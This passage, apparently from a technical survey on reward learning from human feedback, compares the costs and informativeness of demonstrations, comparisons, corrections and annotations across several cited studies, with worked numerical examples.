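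"Budget" here means the number of queries, so one demonstration counts the same as one press of a stop button, regardless of effort. For an effort budget, the useful figure is that one demonstration was as informative as roughly 15 to 20 random comparisons on that grid. A demonstration could have taken ten times as long as a comparison and still been the better choice. However, this figure assumes a perfect demonstrator and poorly chosen comparisons. With only two features, a well-chosen comparison can remove about half of the remaining rewards, so five of them would leave about 3%.

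Giving demonstrations can be physically demanding when people have to move a robot arm by hand. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants rated the physical demand of comparison questions at 3.8 on average, while a separate group that gave demonstrations rated theirs at 31.7. This difference is clear even with 12 people in each group. The comparison questions did not appear to take more mental effort, but a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed in groups this small.

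More feedback of any type may not help if all of it comes from one place. Suppose wet floors and yellow signs always appear together in one building. A reward of −20 for water and 0 for signs then gives every route there the same total as a reward of 0 for water and −20 for signs, or −10 for each. No demonstration, comparison or correction in that building can separate these rewards, but feedback from a second building can if it has a single leak without a sign. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second environment has differences between routes that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce, even unlimited feedback in the first will fail to exclude some wrong reward that feedback in the second would exclude.

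Their algorithm, HSCOT, therefore chooses environments before it chooses questions. It repeatedly adds the environment that exposes the most new constraints on the reward, then picks feedback within those environments the same way. They tested it on 50 small grids and 50 grids containing lava, keeping ten of each for evaluation. On the evaluation grids, regret (the return lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one) was zero in the plain grids with every type of feedback, and close to zero in the lava grids. Spreading the same number of queries at random gave higher regret in every case.

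Where a query falls can matter more than its type. When queries are spread at random, emergency stops even beat comparisons in the lava grids. The simulated teacher mostly pressed stop just before the robot entered the lava, and avoiding lava was the most important thing to learn. Comparisons seldom taught this because two random runs rarely differed in whether they touched the lava.

A person can't run HSCOT as it stands, because it needs a teacher who already knows the true reward in numbers and can list every constraint it implies. Its general advice is easier to apply. After an hour in one building, a trainer will probably learn more about the robot's mistakes, and teach it more, by moving to a different building.

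### Choosing a type by price and availability

The rules so far treat an answer as something the trainer always gives. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, give each type of feedback a cost C_f and a probability ψ_f that the person will provide it. Their robot can already do its task but doesn't know which side effects people mind, such as broken vases. It groups similar states, asks more questions in groups where recent feedback contradicted its model, and picks the feedback type with the highest value of

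$$\frac{\psi_f}{V_f\,C_f} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

V_f measures how far the robot's model still disagrees with the feedback after learning from type *f*, so a smaller value is better. The paper calls it information gain, although it describes what the robot has yet to learn. The second term makes the robot more likely to try types it has seldom used. In this term, *t* is the current round, n_f is the number of times the robot has received type *f*, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After each query, the robot subtracts C_f from its budget.

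Suppose approvals cost 1, people provide them 90% of the time, and V is 0.5. The first term is then 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If corrections cost 3, people provide them 60% of the time, and V is 0.1, their first term is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.0, which is higher than for approvals. If people provided corrections only half the time, it would fall to 1.67, which is lower. The second term can easily outweigh such differences. In round ten, it is 1.52 for a feedback type the robot has received once and 0.68 for one it has received five times.

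One weakness is that the rule could favor a type of feedback that only confirms what the robot already believes, such as approval of an obviously safe action. Like feedback that teaches the robot a lot, it can leave little disagreement.

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated settings: crossing a city with grass and puddles, avoiding vases, pushing a box past hazards, and the Atari game Freeway. In all four, it caused about as much damage as the best alternative, or less. Avoiding damage raised the average trip cost in the city task to 49.2, from 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects. A robot that knew all the penalties from the start averaged 51.4. Corrections alone worked well with little feedback, while approvals needed far more but worked considerably better when the robot also received corrections. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box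 task and after them in the vase task.

Programs supplied the feedback in three of the settings, and Freeway used old recordings of people's play and eye movements. Nobody answered the robot's questions, so the researchers assumed the costs and probabilities.

### Letting the learner discover what is cheap

A system can also learn from experience which type pays off. Kreutzer and Riezler (2019), in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, did this for a program that translates German into English and has to adapt from general text to TED talks. For each sentence, a second neural network, the regulator, chooses between asking for a full correction, asking which words are right, and letting the translator train on its own output. Some versions could also skip the sentence. The regulator earns a reward of

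$$\frac{\Delta}{c + 1}$$

where Δ is the improvement in translation quality on a separate set of sentences and *c* the cost of the feedback. The added 1 prevents division by zero when the feedback is free. A full correction costs one unit for each character the person would have to change, and marking costs one click per marked word. In one pair of examples, correcting a sentence cost 59 and marking the right words in another cost 9.

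Full corrections alone raised the translator's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 0.6 points and took 417,000 character edits. The regulated versions gained 0.4 to 0.5 points with as few as one twenty-third of the edits. They did better than full corrections up to a total of about 80,000 to 120,000 edits, depending on the version, and worse beyond that. The regulator is rewarded only for immediate improvement, so it tends not to request feedback that takes many edits and helps later.

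Most of the saving came from asking people less, since the regulator with three options usually chose self-training. It behaved much like a simple rule that takes the option with the best average record three-quarters of the time and otherwise tries another at random. It showed little sign of having learned which sentences needed human feedback. When Kreutzer and Riezler moved to literary books, self-training alone scored 14.75 without human effort, while full corrections scored 14.53. Studies that claim a mixture of feedback saves effort should therefore also report what the learner achieves with no human feedback.

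The experiments used reference translations instead of people to simulate both the feedback and the effort of giving it. Counting keystrokes and clicks leaves out the time a person needs to read the sentence. If reading took 10 units of effort, the two example sentences would take 69 and 19 units, and the correction would take 3.6 times as much effort as the marking instead of 6.6 times. Kreutzer and Riezler suspect that the strong preference for self-training, which was counted as no effort, comes partly from overstating the effort of human editing and ignoring the computation required.

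### Deciding when to ask

A robot that can get only one type of feedback still has to decide when to ask for it. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025), it asks when its performance gets clearly worse or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It must have some budget left, and it must wait for a while after each question. The agent's reward at each step is

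$$r + \lambda f - c\,q$$

where *r* is the task's own reward, *f* the corrective feedback, λ its weight, and *q* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. Each question therefore costs the agent *c* points, 0.05 in the reported results. A simulated trainer helped a simulated robot arm pick up a cube:

| When the agent asks | Success rate | Share of budget used | Return after paying for questions |
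|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

The rule halved the number of questions compared with asking at every step, but asking at random used slightly fewer and earned a higher return. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which help was about equally useful at any time, and expect timing to matter more in harder tasks. They also report that the rule spread its questions more evenly. But one easy task isn't enough to show that watching for stalled progress is worthwhile. Even asking at every step used only about a quarter of the budget, so the budget never restricted the agent.

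The rule also needs a measure of progress, which here was the distance to the cube. A robot still learning what its trainer wants has no such measure. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an alternative in which the agent asks which of two actions is better only when its top two actions have similar expected rewards. It incurs a fixed penalty for each question. An answer might change the agent's choice if it expects a reward of 5 from turning right and 4.9 from going straight, but probably wouldn't if it expects 5 and −1. The evidence for this version is preliminary.

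Careful selection can make plain scores more useful too. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) tests strategies for choosing which states to score when the budget covers only some of them. A fair test of richer feedback would compare it with scores for states chosen this way rather than at random.

### Paying several advisers

Experts and language models that estimate what untried actions would have earned differ in price and in the errors they make. In *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) work out which estimates to buy to evaluate a finished policy. Like CANDOR, their method uses annotations only in the reward model, so biased annotations don't bias the final estimate but can make it less precise.

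An annotation can do harm even if it costs nothing. Consider one action in one situation, with *n* real records whose rewards have variance σ². The adviser's bias is *e*, the adviser's answers have extra variance *d*, and the old policy chose the action with probability π_b. Ignoring effects on other actions, the first annotation does no harm only if

$$e^2 \le (1-\pi_b)\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2 - d\right)$$

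Suppose the delivery robot turned right in 20% of its past runs, σ² is 4 and *d* is 2. With one real record of a right turn, the right-hand side is 0.8 × (8 − 2) = 4.8, so the adviser may be wrong by up to 2.2 points on average. With 100 records, the right-hand side falls to 1.63 and the limit to 1.3 points, so an adviser has to be more accurate when there is more real data.

In a simulated clinic, Xiang and colleagues compared four artificial advisers, each on its own:

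| Bias | Extra variance | Price | Effect of buying more annotations at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 20 | Error keeps falling |
| Low | High | 5 | Error rises, then falls |
| High | Low | 10 | Error falls, then rises |
| High | High | 1 | Error keeps rising |

The cheapest adviser made things steadily worse. The second adviser's annotations help only in a large batch, so buying one and checking the result would make that adviser look useless. Two advisers with opposite biases can also be more useful together than either alone.

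These effects make it risky to choose annotations one at a time. The algorithm starts with a provisional plan and substitutes a simpler upper bound for the part of the error formula that links different actions. It then looks for a better plan within the budget and repeats the process. The bound is exact for the current plan, so no step can increase the expected error.

With all four advisers, the algorithm reduced the squared error by 20.6% compared with buying no annotations. In a second test, based on 6.1 million records of pupils solving problems, it reduced the error by 10.8% with three language models as advisers. Neither test used human annotations.

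On 30 problems small enough to solve exactly, choosing whatever gave the most improvement per unit of cost led to an error that was on average 3.7% above the best possible. Always taking the largest improvement, regardless of cost, came within 0.3%, and the full algorithm, which starts from the better of these two plans, came within 0.05%. The per-cost rule likely did worse because the number of annotations was also limited, to one for each real record, so a low-cost, mediocre annotation could take the place of a better one. Dividing by cost works well only if the budget is the only limit. A trainer who can comment only once on each run faces a similar limit, and may do better to give the most useful comment even if a quicker one would produce more improvement per second.

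### Tired trainers, refusals and wrong prices

All these rules depend on numbers that can change while the trainer is working. In the door example, a fresh trainer with β = 5 should demonstrate by leading the robot to the right door, even if that takes three times as long as a comparison, because it still gives more information for the same effort (0.56 bits against 0.47). If fatigue lowers β to 2, a comparison gives more than twice as much information as a demonstration for the same effort (0.24 bits against 0.10). A robot that still assumed β = 5 would keep asking for demonstrations and give them too much weight. Tired trainers may also take longer, which makes demonstrations even less attractive, so it makes sense to ask for demanding feedback early in a session and repeat the calibration later. Waiting periods between questions, as in the cube-picking test, might reduce fatigue, but that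 test did not measure this effect.

The average time needed to get an answer depends on how often people refuse and how quickly they do it. Suppose a correction takes 20 seconds and people skip half of the requests after 2 seconds. On average, two requests then take 22 seconds and produce one correction. A rule that counts the full 20 seconds for every request would estimate 40 seconds per correction and might wrongly switch to marks. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that the chance of an answer is the same in every state. If trainers tend to skip the junctions they find confusing, the robot will get corrections mainly where the right action is obvious, and its average response rate won't show that the confusing junctions are being skipped.

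Misjudging the time or effort a type of feedback takes does harm only if it changes the designer's choice, and the harm depends on how far the true figure lies past the break-even point. Suppose explained marks teach 1.54 times as much as plain ones, and a designer chooses them believing they take 1.19 times as long. If they really take 1.6 times as long, the designer has picked the wrong type but loses only 4% of the possible learning, whereas if they take three times as long, the loss is about half. Time is easy to measure during a session, so a system can correct such mistakes after a few answers, but mental effort is harder to track.

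Errors about quality are harder to detect than errors about time. When Xiang and colleagues estimated each adviser's bias and variance from 20 trial answers per action and situation, the plan still improved on buying no annotations by 19.1% in the clinic and 8.5% with the pupils' records, so it tolerated moderate mistakes. But with 100 situations, ten actions and three language models, these estimates require 60,000 trial answers. That is affordable with language models, but with human experts, finding out whom to ask would cost far more than most projects could spend on the feedback itself.
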